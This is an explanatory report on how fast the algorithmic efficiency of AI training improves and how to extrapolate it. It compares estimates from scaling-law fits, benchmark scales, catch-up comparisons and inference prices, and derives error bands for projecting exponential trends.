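# Extrapolating AI efficiency trends when the long-run limits are unknown

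## What AI efficiency means and what is being projected

The algorithmic efficiency of an AI method measures how little computation the method needs to reach a fixed level of performance. Developers have raised it year after year since neural networks took over the field in the early 2010s. A few years after one laboratory trains a leading model, others can usually match it with a fraction of the computation, because researchers have found better network designs, training procedures and data. Many AI forecasts assume that these gains will continue at roughly their recent pace. Judging that assumption requires separating efficiency gains from growth in the computing power a dollar buys and growth in the amount companies spend.

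### Computation, loss and the law that links them

Training a neural network means repeatedly adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to improve its outputs. The arithmetic this takes is counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), such as a single multiplication of two decimal numbers. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) uses a standard approximation for language models, C ≈ 6ND, where C is the training computation in FLOP, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10^24 FLOP.

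The largest runs are now well beyond that. Our World in Data, using a database kept by the research group Epoch AI, puts OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra of September 2026 at about 9.4 × 10^26 FLOP, the highest estimate for any model. It also finds that the training computation of notable models has grown roughly 4.3-fold a year since 2010. About half of the notable models have no figure, including many of the newest leading ones. Outsiders can guess badly, and their errors carry over into efficiency estimates based on those guesses. According to a Chinese news report, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, wrote in December 2026 that people tend to overestimate the computation behind the company's models, and that most of the Claude models released that year took less than 10^26 FLOP each.

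Pretraining loss is one measure of a language model's performance. In pretraining, the first stage of development, the model learns to predict the next token in a huge body of text. The loss measures how badly it does this on text held back from training. At each position the model assigns a probability p to the token that actually comes next, and the loss is the average of −ln p. A model that always gives the right token a probability of one in ten has a loss of ln 10, or about 2.3. If the probability is one in five, the loss is about 1.6. Some researchers instead report perplexity, which is e raised to the loss (10 and 5 in these examples), so log-perplexity is another name for loss.

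OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposes this number as a common metric for comparing developers because, he argues, most AI techniques merely harness an intelligence that comes from training a good predictor. He published it for OpenAI's own models. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, count 13 of these models since GPT-3.5, all scored on the same set of text from the company's codebase. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that the number does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches a model to write code or solve science problems. But he also calls it an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*,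 adds that scores vary with how text is cut into tokens and with the data set, which makes model families hard to compare.

Loss falls as computation rises, and it does so regularly enough to fit a formula, which researchers call a scaling law:

L = L0 + a·C^(-b)

Here L is the pretraining loss and C is the training computation. L0 is the irreducible loss, which remains however much computation a developer uses because text is never fully predictable. The constant a sets the size of the removable part, and the exponent b sets how fast that part shrinks. The formula simplifies the one Ho and colleagues start from, L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β, which has separate terms for parameters (N) and data (D), and in which E is the same as L0. If a developer divides a given amount of computation optimally between parameters and data, both terms shrink at the same rate and b equals αβ/(α + β).

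Epoch AI's central estimates in one of its forecasting models, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28, give a b of about 0.15. Ten times the computation then removes only about 30% of the removable loss, and halving that loss takes about 90 times the computation. Efficiency gains are such large numbers because a new method that cuts the removable loss by 30% at the same computation is equivalent to a tenfold larger training run.

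The scaling law has no proof. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) notes that it has held across a millionfold range of model sizes, but describes scaling laws as empirical regularities that may break down at untested scales.

### Efficiency at fixed performance

Computer scientists have long judged algorithms by how much computation they need. Everyone agrees on what it means to sort a list, so sorting methods can be compared by the number of steps they take. Quicksort needs on the order of n log n steps for a list of n items, while many cruder methods need n². Machine learning researchers, by contrast, reported record accuracies but said little about the computation required. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, also complain that the records came in units that nobody could compare. Even within one unit, a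 five-point rise from 94.99% to 99.99% is far more impressive than one from 89% to 94%.

Hernandez and Brown measured efficiency by holding performance constant and counting the operations needed to reach it. They found that by 2019, newer designs could match the accuracy of AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, with 44 times less computation. Ho and colleagues apply the same definition to language models. One algorithm is twice as efficient as another if it achieves the same result with half the computation, and three times as efficient if it needs only a third.

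The definition doesn't specify which measure of performance to hold fixed. Ho and colleagues use the loss on standard texts and deliberately exclude improvements that come after pretraining, such as better fine-tuning or prompting a model to reason step by step. A test of knowledge or skill also captures those improvements. Bengio and colleagues observe that OpenAI's GPT-5 probably took less computation to train than GPT-4.5 but scored higher on a set of PhD-level science questions. Pretraining loss could miss much of that gain. Epoch AI, which has built an index of general capability for this kind of comparison, uses the term "software efficiency".

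### Chips, money and effective compute

A better chip performs more operations per dollar or per kilowatt-hour, and a bigger budget buys more operations, but neither changes how many operations a given method needs. Only algorithmic efficiency lowers that number. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) likewise distinguishes two reasons why training a model of a given ability gets cheaper: each dollar buys more computation, and the training requires less of it.

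Dollar prices mix algorithmic progress with hardware progress. In DawnBench, a contest for cheap and fast training, entrants cut the cost of training an image recognition model to a set accuracy from $2,323 to $12.60, a factor of 184. Hernandez and Brown found only a tenfold drop in the operations needed to reach the same accuracy, over a different and longer period. The price drop also reflects cheaper cloud services, better chips and fuller use of each chip's capacity. Treating it all as algorithmic progress and then adding a separate hardware trend would count the hardware gains twice.

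Kept apart, the three trends multiply:

effective compute = dollars spent × FLOP per dollar × algorithmic efficiency

The first two factors give physical computation. The third, efficiency, is measured relative to a base year, in which it equals 1. Epoch AI's forecasting model has this structure. In that model, the largest training run of 2023 cost $61 million and a leading chip yielded 4 × 10^17 FLOP per dollar, which together give about 2.4 × 10^25 physical FLOP. If spending then doubled in a year, chips gave 1.4 times as much computation per dollar, and efficiency tripled, physical computation would grow 2.8-fold and effective compute 8.4-fold. In the scaling law, the efficiency multiplier G multiplies physical computation C, so that L = L0 + a·(G·C)^(-b), and a developer can move down the same curve by raising either G or C.

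Hernandez and Brown gave an early estimate of the product of computation and efficiency. Between 2012 and 2018, the computation used in the largest experiments rose 300,000-fold and efficiency on their image task rose 25-fold, so the product rose 7.5 million-fold. This figure represents how far researchers would have had to scale up the methods of 2012, with more computation, parameters and data but no new ideas, to reach the results of 2018. Nobody could have run that experiment, and Hernandez and Brown call this part of their paper speculative.

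Effective compute is also a simplification because it combines every kind of improvement into one number. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, uses the concept but notes its limitations. An innovation might cut the compute needed by a factor of two for a small model and by a factor of ten for a very large one. Progress may also be faster at reducing the compute needed for existing capabilities than at reaching new ones. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) develops the first point and finds that the measured rate of progress depends strongly on which older algorithm is used as the baseline.

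### What compounding does to a disagreement

Bengio and colleagues report that language models become about 3x more efficient each year, though the data are compatible with anything from 2x to 6x. Forecasters compound this rate each year, so a range that is modest over one year widens the further ahead they project.

| Gain per year | After 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| 2x | 32x | 1,024x |
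| 3x | 243x | about 59,000x |
| 6x | about 7,800x | about 60 million x |

If two forecasts differ only in whether efficiency improves 3x or 6x a year, their results differ by a factor of 2 after one year, 32 after five and about 1,000 after ten. Over the four years to 2030, 6x a year would give a factor of about 1,300, while 2x or 3x would give 16 or 81. Bengio and colleagues write that progress at the upper end of current estimates could let developers match existing capabilities with 10 to 100 times less computation by 2030, a range that fits 2x or 3x a year rather than 6x.

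These multipliers affect who can afford to train a capable model. Bengio and colleagues estimate that the computation for a frontier training run costs roughly $500 million. If efficiency improved threefold a year and chip prices stayed the same, an equally good model would cost about $2 million after five years, which a start-up or a well-funded university could afford. At sixfold a year, it would cost about $64,000, and many more developers could pay for it. Both figures cover only the final training run, not the experiments that precede it, and assume that the better methods become known outside the laboratories that invent them. A government that wants to restrict a dangerous capability by watching the few companies able to pay for it would need to know which rate to plan for.

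The projection is also used to estimate when new capabilities will appear. Epoch AI's model starts from an estimate of the effective compute needed for AI that could transform the economy, then finds the year in which the product of spending, hardware and efficiency exceeds it. Such dates are less sensitive to the rate of efficiency gains than the multipliers are. If physical computation stayed constant, a capability that needs 1,000 times today's effective compute would arrive in 6.3 years if efficiency tripled every year, and in 3.9 years if it grew sixfold. If physical computation also grew 4.3-fold a year, the capability would arrive in 2.7 or 2.1 years. A forecaster who is badly wrong about the price of a capability in 2031 can therefore still be roughly right about when it first appears, as long as the estimated compute requirement is correct.

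### Uncertain numbers and uncertain shapes

All of this arithmetic assumes a steady yearly rate. Suppose a ten-year-old is 140 centimetres tall and has been growing about 6 centimetres a year. If the true rate is between 5 and 7 centimetres, the child will be between 150 and 154 centimetres tall at twelve. This is parameter uncertainty, which is doubt about a number inside a model whose form one accepts. Extending the same line to age thirty gives an adult of 2.6 metres. A more precise yearly rate would not fix this error, because children have a growth spurt and then stop growing. Doubt about whether the line is straight, bends upward or levels off is structural uncertainty. Better measurement of past growth reduces parameter uncertainty but may leave structural uncertainty almost unchanged.

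AI efficiency involves both parameter and structural uncertainty. The range from 2x to 6x is parameter uncertainty. The structural uncertainty is about whether gains will stay exponential, slow down, speed up as AI systems take over more of the research, or reach a ceiling (the greatest efficiency that any method could achieve). Epoch AI's model includes a ceiling, but the default range for it comes from a poll of the group's own staff, which suggests that there is little evidence to base it on.

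Bengio and colleagues present four scenarios for AI capabilities in 2030, developed with the OECD, and pair each with a precedent from an earlier technology. The speed of passenger aircraft climbed quickly from 1930 to 1960, then levelled off at about 500 knots. Antibiotic discovery flourished from the 1940s to the 1960s and slowed once the easy finds were gone. The computing power of chips doubled about every two years for five decades, and DNA sequencing improved faster than exponentially between 2000 and 2020. An engineer in 1950 could not have predicted the plateau in aircraft speeds from a chart of past speeds. The scenarios concern what AI systems can do rather than how efficiently developers train them, but efficiency trends are hard to extrapolate for the same reason. Bengio and colleagues consider all four scenarios plausible, including a stall before 2030.

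In the medium term, the next five to ten years, a steady trend, a gently slowing one and one with a distant ceiling may all give similar projections, much as the child's height at twelve hardly depends on the height at which growth will end. In the long run, after those years, the ceiling could determine the outcome. Extrapolation is therefore defensible only for the medium term, where the recent trend is a fair guide even though nobody knows where it ends. Even medium-term projections would fail if the ceiling were close to what present methods achieve, or if there were a trend break, a lasting change in the rate, within the next few years.

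Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, argues that extending past data with a simple model fails for AI beyond a few years, because the important changes come from tasks that current systems cannot do at all. As evidence, he cites a 2016 table of what AI could do, which did not include programming, mathematics or question answering. He accepts that the method is well tested in many fields and often reliable for tasks that AI systems can already do. For longer forecasts, he prefers to reason from the human brain, which shows that an efficient enough learning algorithm exists, and from how much computation it might take to find one. He treats each order of magnitude as equally likely, from what developers have already used up to 10^45 FLOP, and estimates roughly a 20% chance of finding such an algorithm by 2030.

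But that calculation also extrapolates, because it assumes that cumulative computation will grow about a thousandfold by the end of the decade. Erdil objects mainly to projecting abilities, and much less to projecting the inputs that produce them. His objection applies less to efficiency at fixed performance, which by definition concerns something a system has already done. It still applies to predicting what new things AI will be able to do with a given amount of effective compute, which can't be inferred from the efficiency trend alone.

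## How the past rate of efficiency improvement is measured

A new AI model usually combines better methods with more computation, so researchers cannot measure efficiency gains from its performance alone. They instead compare many models, and for each one they need a release date, an estimate of the training computation and a measure of performance. Companies often keep the computation secret, and most tests stop being useful within a few years because new models answer nearly every question correctly. Researchers work around these problems in four main ways, which give central estimates of efficiency improvement from about 3x to 60x a year.

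### Fitting loss to size, data and date

The best-known estimate uses pretraining loss. Ho and colleagues collected results for about 400 language models from 2012 to 2023. They could use the 231 that had a known date, parameter count, training data size and loss on one of three standard text collections (two from Wikipedia and an older one called Penn Treebank).

They start from the scaling law with separate terms for parameters (N) and training tokens (D), and add time to it. They assume that a better method works like a larger model or a larger data set, and that this bonus grows exponentially with the date:

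L = (A/N^α)·e^(−μt) + (B/D^β)·e^(−νt)

Here t is the number of years since a base year, and μ and ν are the yearly rates at which the two parts of the loss shrink when N and D stay the same. The equation has no irreducible loss because the data were too noisy to estimate it. Ho and colleagues found that including it barely changed the result. With their fitted numbers for WikiText-103, one of the Wikipedia collections, the equation becomes:

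L = e^(0.913 − 0.004t − 0.068·ln(N/N0)) + e^(0.771 − 0.036t − 0.040·ln(D/D0))

N0 and D0 are the smallest model and data sizes in the data set. In the first term, a year of progress has the same effect as raising ln N by 0.004/0.068, or about 0.06. In the second, it has the same effect as raising ln D by 0.036/0.040, or 0.90. Because computation C ≈ 6ND, together these equal a gain in ln C of 0.96 a year. The computation needed for a fixed loss therefore halves every ln 2/0.96 years, or about 8.7 months.

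Ho and colleagues repeated the fit on random resamples of their data and report a median halving time of 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. A halving time of h months means a yearly gain of 2^(12/h), so their estimate is 2.7x a year, with an interval of 1.8x to 6.3x. Bengio and colleagues give a range of 2x to 6x, citing a 2024 study, which matches this interval after rounding.

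Erdil and Besiroglu (2022) had earlier found a similar rate for image classifiers. In *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, they fitted a related model to results on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs. They estimated that the computation needed to reach a given accuracy halved every nine months (95% interval 4 to 25 months), a 2.5x efficiency gain per year.

The overall rate for language models is more reliable than its two components, μ and ν. Neither component differs significantly from zero on its own, and in the resampled data one tends to be high when the other is low. The method therefore cannot be used to determine whether developers learned to make better use of parameters or of data. It also cannot separate better data from better use of the same data. Ho and colleagues also tried about 90 versions of the equation. Pooling the ten best gives a median halving time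 of 7.8 months and a wider interval, from 1.5 to 17.6 months.

Compounded from 2014 to 2023, the estimate implies a gain of about 22,000x, but no comparison in the data set shows a gain of even 10,000x. This is partly because nobody trained very large models with 2014 methods, so the comparison that could confirm the figure does not exist.

A more serious problem is that developers may choose how much computation to use based on how good their methods are. *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (Whitfill, 2025) shows how this could distort the estimate of efficiency gains. If the laboratories with the best methods in any given year also train the largest models, some of the improvement due to their methods is attributed to computation, and the estimate is too low. The estimate is too high if the laboratories with less computation have the better methods.

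In February 2026, Ho reviewed all the published estimates in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. He concedes that, because of this bias, true growth could be as much as nine times slower than his earlier paper found. He also reports that, with updated data, that paper's central estimate is still about 3x a year, but its interval now runs from 1.5x to 64x. The 2x to 6x range in Bengio and colleagues' report therefore understates the uncertainty, even for this one method.

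### Putting many benchmarks on one scale

Unlike pretraining loss, scores on benchmarks of knowledge and skill also reflect later training. But each benchmark covers only a narrow range of ability, so none suits both the weakest and the strongest models. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combines 38 benchmarks into one scale, using 1,324 scores from 179 models. Many models were tested on several benchmarks, which links the easy ones to the hard ones.

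The calculation gives each model a single ability and each benchmark a single difficulty:

score = σ(s·(ability − difficulty))

The function σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1, and s sets its steepness for each benchmark. A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. A computer adjusts the abilities, difficulties and slopes until the predicted scores are as close as possible to the real ones. Zero on the scale is the difficulty of WinoGrande, an older test of common sense. The original GPT-4 has an estimated ability of 1.60, and GPT-5 has 2.65.

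This first step uses neither dates nor computation. The second step brings them in:

ability = k·ln C + q

C is the training computation, k is how much ability increases with extra computation, and q is the quality of the method. Estimating k requires models that share the same method but differ in computation. Ho, Denain and colleagues had three such families, Meta's LLaMA, LLaMA 2 and LLaMA 3.1, with four models in each, and the average k was 0.168. They then calculated q for every model with a known C and found that it rose by 0.297 a year among the most capable models. Getting the same increase in ability from computation alone would take e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, times as much computation, which is their central estimate of the yearly efficiency gain.

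The result depends heavily on k, which is estimated from twelve models. Using only LLaMA 2 gives a k of 0.20 and a gain of 4x a year, while using only LLaMA 3.1 gives 0.12 and 20x. Ho, Denain and colleagues don't know why LLaMA 3.1 differs so much. Across the three families, the interval runs from 1x (no progress) to 50x.

Other analyses of the same scores differ too widely to settle the rate. Estimating k from every model with a known computation gives only 2.7x a year, which is probably too low. Newer models tend to have both more computation and better methods, so this estimate again attributes too much of the improvement to computation. A plain regression of ability on computation and date gives 20x a year.

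As a check that requires no estimate of k, Ho, Denain and colleagues also sorted models into narrow bands of ability and compared the models within each band. They drew a line through the models that had reached that level of ability with less computation than any earlier model. In the ten bands with enough models, the yearly efficiency gain ranged from 2x to 400x, with a median of about 10x.

Comparing a single pair of models can be very misleading. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed about as well, with roughly a fifth of the training computation. If efficiency improved that much every month, it would rise by a factor of 5^12, or about 244 million, in a year. Most of the fivefold gap must reflect differences between the two companies, since methods did not become five times better in a month.

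### The smallest training run that reaches a score

*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), uses this kind of direct comparison as its main method. MIRI is a non-profit concerned with the risks of advanced AI. Scher took estimates of training computation from Epoch AI and scores from the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. The index averages ten benchmarks.

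For each threshold on the index (5 points, 10 points and so on), Scher listed the models from 2023 to 2025 that had reached it with less training computation than any earlier model. He then fitted a straight line to the logarithm of their computation against the date. The median slope across the thresholds corresponds to an efficiency gain of 16x a year. An average weighted toward the thresholds he trusted more is 57x, which he rounds to 60x. Taking other evidence into account, he expected about 20x over the following year, with an 80% interval from 2x to 200x.

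The lines are based on few models. At 45 points, six models released within seven months imply a gain of 30,000x a year, while at 50 points two models imply 2x. One critic argued that the high result came from Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, two very large models whose developers were widely thought to have made up for poor methods by using more computation. If the first model to reach a score used more computation than it needed, a later model of ordinary efficiency makes progress look faster than it was. Grok 3 was the first to pass 45 points, and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so about a week later with far less computation.

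When Scher recalculated without the two models, the weighted average fell from 57x to 44x and the median stayed at 16x. The critic accepted that the models were not the main cause. The median is still the safer figure, since removing two models noticeably changed the average.

Another bias comes from picking the smallest training run at each threshold, which favours models whose computation is underestimated. An early version of the analysis gave about 200x because of such mistakes. Many recent models also reason at length before answering, so they reach a score with less training but more computation per answer. OpenAI's o1 is also missing because there is no good estimate of its computation. It might have reached Grok 3's level earlier and with less computation, which would have made the line for that level less steep.

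### Catching up and moving the frontier

MIRI distinguishes two kinds of progress that other estimates often mix. Catch-up progress is the reduction in the computation needed to match what an earlier model has done. Frontier progress is the improvement in the most capable models that comes from better methods, at a given level of computation.

Catch-up progress can be faster because followers learn from leaders. They know that the goal is achievable, and they may know roughly how the leader got there. They can also train a small model on the output of a large one, a technique called distillation. Epoch AI gives the early example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the capabilities of a larger model, BERT, with 3% of BERT's training computation. That figure excludes the computation used to train BERT itself. Distillation reduces the computation needed for an existing capability, but by itself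 it does not give the leading laboratory a more capable model.

Catch-up progress is also easier to observe than frontier progress. Measuring frontier progress requires knowing how well older training methods would have worked with today's computation, and hardly anyone trains a huge model with outdated methods. The two measurement methods that fit equations use a formula to estimate these missing results, so their accuracy depends on how accurate the formula is.

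Catch-up progress determines when a start-up or a hostile group could afford to train a model as capable as today's best. At Scher's median of 16x a year, the cost of a $500 million training run would fall to about $2 million in two years, compared with five at 3x. When AI systems first gain a new ability depends on frontier progress, so a forecaster who used 16x or 60x to predict this would probably expect new abilities much too soon.

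### The price of using a model

The computation behind each answer is usually secret too, but companies publish their prices. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, used these prices to estimate efficiency gains in inference, which means running a model after training. They collected archived prices from April 2024 to November 2025 and multiplied them by the number of tokens each model used to complete a benchmark. The token count matters because a reasoning model can use so many tokens that its answers are expensive even at a low price per token.

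They then fitted this equation:

ln(price) = β0 + β1·logit(score) + β2·t

The logit of a score y is ln(y/(1 − y)), which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. The coefficient β2 is the yearly change in the logarithm of the price at a fixed score. The main sample leaves out any model with a lower score and a higher price than an earlier model, since few customers would choose it.

A falling price can also reflect cheaper chips or thinner profit margins. To limit the effect of margins, Gundlach and colleagues looked separately at open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Many companies can offer such a model, so competition should keep its price close to the cost of running it. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the price of open-weight models fell by a factor of 4.6 a year. Hardware costs for the same performance fell about 30% a year, a factor of 1/0.7,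 or 1.43. Dividing 4.6 by 1.43 leaves an improvement of 3.2x a year from better methods, with a 90% interval from 1.5x to 6.8x. The same calculation gives 3.3x a year on a set of mathematics competition problems.

The GPQA estimate uses 35 prices, some of them for the same model at different dates. Its interval is also too narrow because it ignores uncertainty in the hardware trend. The gain on GPQA Diamond becomes a slight loss, 0.85x a year, when the sample includes open-weight models that earlier ones had beaten, although the interval reaches up to 1.7x. The rate also varies with the level of performance. Before any adjustment for hardware, and with closed models included, prices fell 1.7x a year in the lowest band of GPQA scores and 31x a year in the highest.

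Efficiency can also improve at different rates in inference and training. A developer can train a small model for longer than would be optimal, so that it takes less computation to run but more to train for its size. In the simplest case, when developers always divide computation optimally between parameters and data, training computation grows with roughly the square of model size. A method that allowed a model three times smaller to do the same job would then cut the computation needed to run it threefold and training computation ninefold. The 3.2x figure is therefore useful evidence that methods are improving quickly, but not a second measurement of the rate Ho and colleagues estimated.

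### Estimates from 2026

*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) uses the largest data set so far, which covers 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025 and their scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. Its regression resembles that of Ho and colleagues, but uses a test score in place of loss and estimates a separate efficiency for each major developer. The separate estimates address part of Whitfill's objection, because a company with consistently better methods no longer distorts the estimated effect of computation.

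Mertens and colleagues found that methods shared across the industry cut the computation needed for a given score by a factor of 7.5 between the first period in their data (late 2022 to autumn 2023) and the last (mid-2024 to early 2025). The midpoints of these periods are about 1.6 years apart, so the gain is roughly 3.5x a year. On a set of hard mathematics problems, the factor was 11, or about 4.4x a year.

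Individual models in their data also stray far from the average. Microsoft's models were about 60 times as efficient as those of small developers, and DeepSeek's 2.3 times. Even among models from the same company and period, those at the 90th percentile used their computation 41 times as efficiently as those at the 10th. With so much variation, measured progress will be much faster if a method follows only the record-holders than if it follows the average. The smallest training run that could reach a low fixed score shrank 50-fold among the major developers, and about 8,000-fold with small developers included. Over a little more than two years, that is roughly 6x and 60x a year, from the same models and test that gave 3.5x.

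At the frontier, by contrast, Mertens and colleagues attribute 80–90% of performance to computation. The best model in their last period, GPT-4.5, used almost 5,000 times as much computation as the best model in their first. This finding may depend on when the data end, which is a few months before GPT-5 outperformed GPT-4.5 with what was probably a smaller training run.

*Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (Gundlach, 2026) uses a much more controlled source, a public contest called the NanoGPT speedrun. Contestants try to train a small language model to a fixed loss as fast as possible, using the same eight chips and the same data. Every record is fully documented, so Gundlach could estimate the operations used rather than guess from outside information. Efficiency improved about 30x over seven years compared with 2019 methods, or 1.6x a year. Adding a rough estimate of the gains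 from better data and better use of data raises the total to about 300x, or 2.2x a year.

The contest avoids most of the problems of secret computation and incomparable tests, but its models have only about 124 million parameters. Some winning techniques may work only at that size, and the contest cannot measure innovations that mainly help large models. Its rate of improvement is therefore a poor guide to the rate at leading laboratories.

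The table converts all these results to a yearly gain. The percentage after each interval is the probability that its authors attach to it.

| Source | What is held fixed | Gain per year | Interval | Halving time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and Besiroglu | Image classification accuracy | 2.5x | 1.4x to 8x (95%) | 9 months |
| Ho and colleagues | Loss on standard texts | 2.7x | 1.8x to 6.3x (95%); later 1.5x to 64x | 8.4 months |
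| Ho, Denain and colleagues | Ability on a scale from 38 benchmarks | 6x | 1x to 50x (95%) | 4.6 months |
| MIRI | Index score, smallest training run | 16x (median) to 57x (weighted average) | 2x to 200x (80%), around an overall guess of 20x | 3.0 to 2.1 months |
| Gundlach and colleagues | GPQA Diamond score, cost of inference | 3.2x | 1.5x to 6.8x (90%) | 7.1 months |
| Mertens and colleagues | MMLU-Pro score, industry average | about 3.5x | none for the yearly rate | 6.6 months |
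| Gundlach | Loss of a small model, same data | 1.6x | none | 17 months |

### Why the estimates differ

Several of these numbers are close to 3x, but their agreement is only weak evidence for any one of them, because they describe quantities that could easily have differed. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a post revised in February 2026, lists three of them together: Epoch AI's halving time of 8 months, the 3x a year from *The Price of Progress*, and a guess of about 4x a year that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made in 2025. The first concerns pretraining up to 2023, the second concerns the cost of running models in 2024 and 2025, and the third comes without a published calculation.

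*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) finds that estimates of the rate differ by an order of magnitude. The table shows a similar spread, with the longest halving time about eight times the shortest.

Much of this disagreement comes from measuring different things. Mertens and colleagues' figures are the best evidence of this because they come from one data set. Switching from the industry average to the record-holders raises their rate from 3.5x to between 6x and 60x a year, which accounts for most of the gap between the low estimates and Scher's. Estimates also depend on what counts as an improvement. Including better data raises the speedrun rate from 1.6x to 2.2x, and tests of skill capture some of the gains from later training that loss leaves out. These differences explain why the lowest estimate comes from small models trained on fixed data and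 the highest from the model that reached a given score with the least compute.

The estimates would vary widely even if everyone measured the same thing, because there is little data. The interval in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, from 1x to 50x, is almost as wide as the range of central estimates in the table, and much of that width comes from uncertainty about k. New data raised the upper end of Ho and colleagues' interval about tenfold. It is therefore impossible to say exactly how much of the spread comes from thin data and how much from differences in definition. Those differences can explain why some estimates are higher than others, but there is too little data to make any of the estimates precise, especially for frontier progress since 2024.

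More outside estimates of the same kind will not help much while how much computation most leading models used remains secret. Experiments that remove one innovation at a time avoid some of these problems, as do the loss curves that laboratories have begun to publish.

Ho's best guess in Epoch AI's review is 10x a year once later training is included, with an 80% interval from 2x to 50x. As a check, he compares OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b of 2025 with GPT-3 of 2020, which took about as much training computation but scored far lower on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. From how MMLU scores rise with computation, he infers a gain of 2x to 5x a year, which is below his best guess but within his interval. For forecasts of new abilities, a central rate between 3x and 10x fits this evidence better than 16x or 60x, which describe how fast the cheapest followers catch up.

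## Projecting an exponential trend and how the error grows

Forecasting from a past rate of improvement requires choosing where the projected line starts, how far to extend it and how wide an error band to draw around it. The best-tested method comes from research on the costs of ordinary products such as plastics, transistors and solar panels. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, start from Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. They use a generalised version in which each technology's cost changes by its own roughly constant percentage a year.

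The costs of different technologies change at very different rates. After inflation, coal costs about what it did in 1890, and nuclear electricity in the US became two or three times more expensive over the decades after the first commercial plant opened. The price of a watt of solar capacity fell by a factor of about 2,330 between 1956 and 2013. To address whether such trends can be expected to last, Farmer and Lafond work out how wrong a simple extrapolation should be, then check the result against decades of cost data.

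### A random walk with drift

Their model is a random walk with drift:

y(t) = y(t−1) + μ + n(t)

Here y(t) is the natural logarithm of the cost in year t, and μ is the drift, the average yearly change. The noise n(t) is a random shock with mean zero and standard deviation K. The model also applies to algorithmic efficiency, since the computation needed for a fixed level of performance is a kind of unit cost, measured in FLOP instead of dollars. If y is the logarithm of efficiency instead of cost, y rises with progress, and a threefold gain per year means a drift of ln 3, or about 1.10.

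The more common approach is to fit a straight line to the logarithms by regression:

y(t) = y(0) + μt + e(t)

The two equations look alike, but shocks last a single year in the regression and accumulate in the random walk. Suppose efficiency has been tripling every year and should have reached 81x after four years, but a lucky discovery has doubled it to 162x. If the forecaster already knows the trend line, the regression predicts 243x for the following year, the same as without the discovery. The random walk starts from 162x and predicts 486x. The random walk is the more natural choice for efficiency, because researchers usually keep using a better method once they find it.

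In the random walk, accumulating shocks also widen the range of possible outcomes each year, even for a forecaster who knows the true drift exactly, whereas with regression that forecaster's range would stay constant. Farmer and Lafond found the random walk more accurate on average, especially over short horizons.

It has a weakness, though. The estimated drift is the average of the yearly changes, and in that average all the intermediate values cancel. Only the two ends of the record matter:

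estimated μ = (last value − first value) / number of yearly changes

An unusual first or last year can therefore distort the whole projection.

### Where the error formula comes from

Suppose a forecaster has a record of m yearly changes and wants to look τ years ahead. She takes the latest value and adds τ times her estimated drift. The real outcome will be the latest value plus τ times the true drift, plus τ new shocks. Subtracting one from the other gives the forecast error:

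error = τ × (true drift − estimated drift) + the sum of τ future shocks

The variances of independent shocks add up, so the future shocks contribute τK². The estimated drift is an average of m changes, each with variance K², so its own variance is K²/m. Multiplying an error by τ multiplies its variance by τ², which makes the contribution of the drift K²τ²/m. Past shocks caused the error in the drift and future shocks are independent of them, so the forecaster can add the two contributions:

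variance of the error = K²(τ + τ²/m)

The τ inside the brackets represents future random shocks, which more past data cannot reduce. The τ²/m term represents uncertainty about the true drift, which shrinks as the record gets longer. The two terms are equal when the horizon is as long as the record. When the horizon is much shorter than the record, the random shocks dominate and the standard deviation grows with the square root of the horizon. When it is much longer, the error in the drift dominates and the standard deviation grows in proportion to the horizon.

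With ten years of data, K = 0.3 and a gain of 3x a year, the standard deviation of the estimated drift is 0.3/√10, or about 0.095, so a one-standard-deviation range for the yearly gain runs from 2.7x to 3.3x. This uncertainty hardly affects a projection for next year, but over 20 years it alone makes the projection uncertain by a factor of almost 7 in either direction.

| Years ahead | Central projection | One-standard-deviation band | Share of variance from the uncertain drift |
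|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3x | 2.2x to 4.1x | 9% |
| 5 | 243x | 107x to 553x | 33% |
| 10 | about 59,000x | about 15,000x to 226,000x | 50% |
| 20 | about 3.5 billion x | about 340 million x to 36 billion x | 67% |

The band extends a factor of 2.3 above and below the projection at five years, and a factor of about ten at 20 years. The outcome should fall outside the band about one time in three. These errors look smaller when expressed as time. With efficiency tripling every year, a factor of 2.3 is about nine months of progress, and a factor of ten is about two years.

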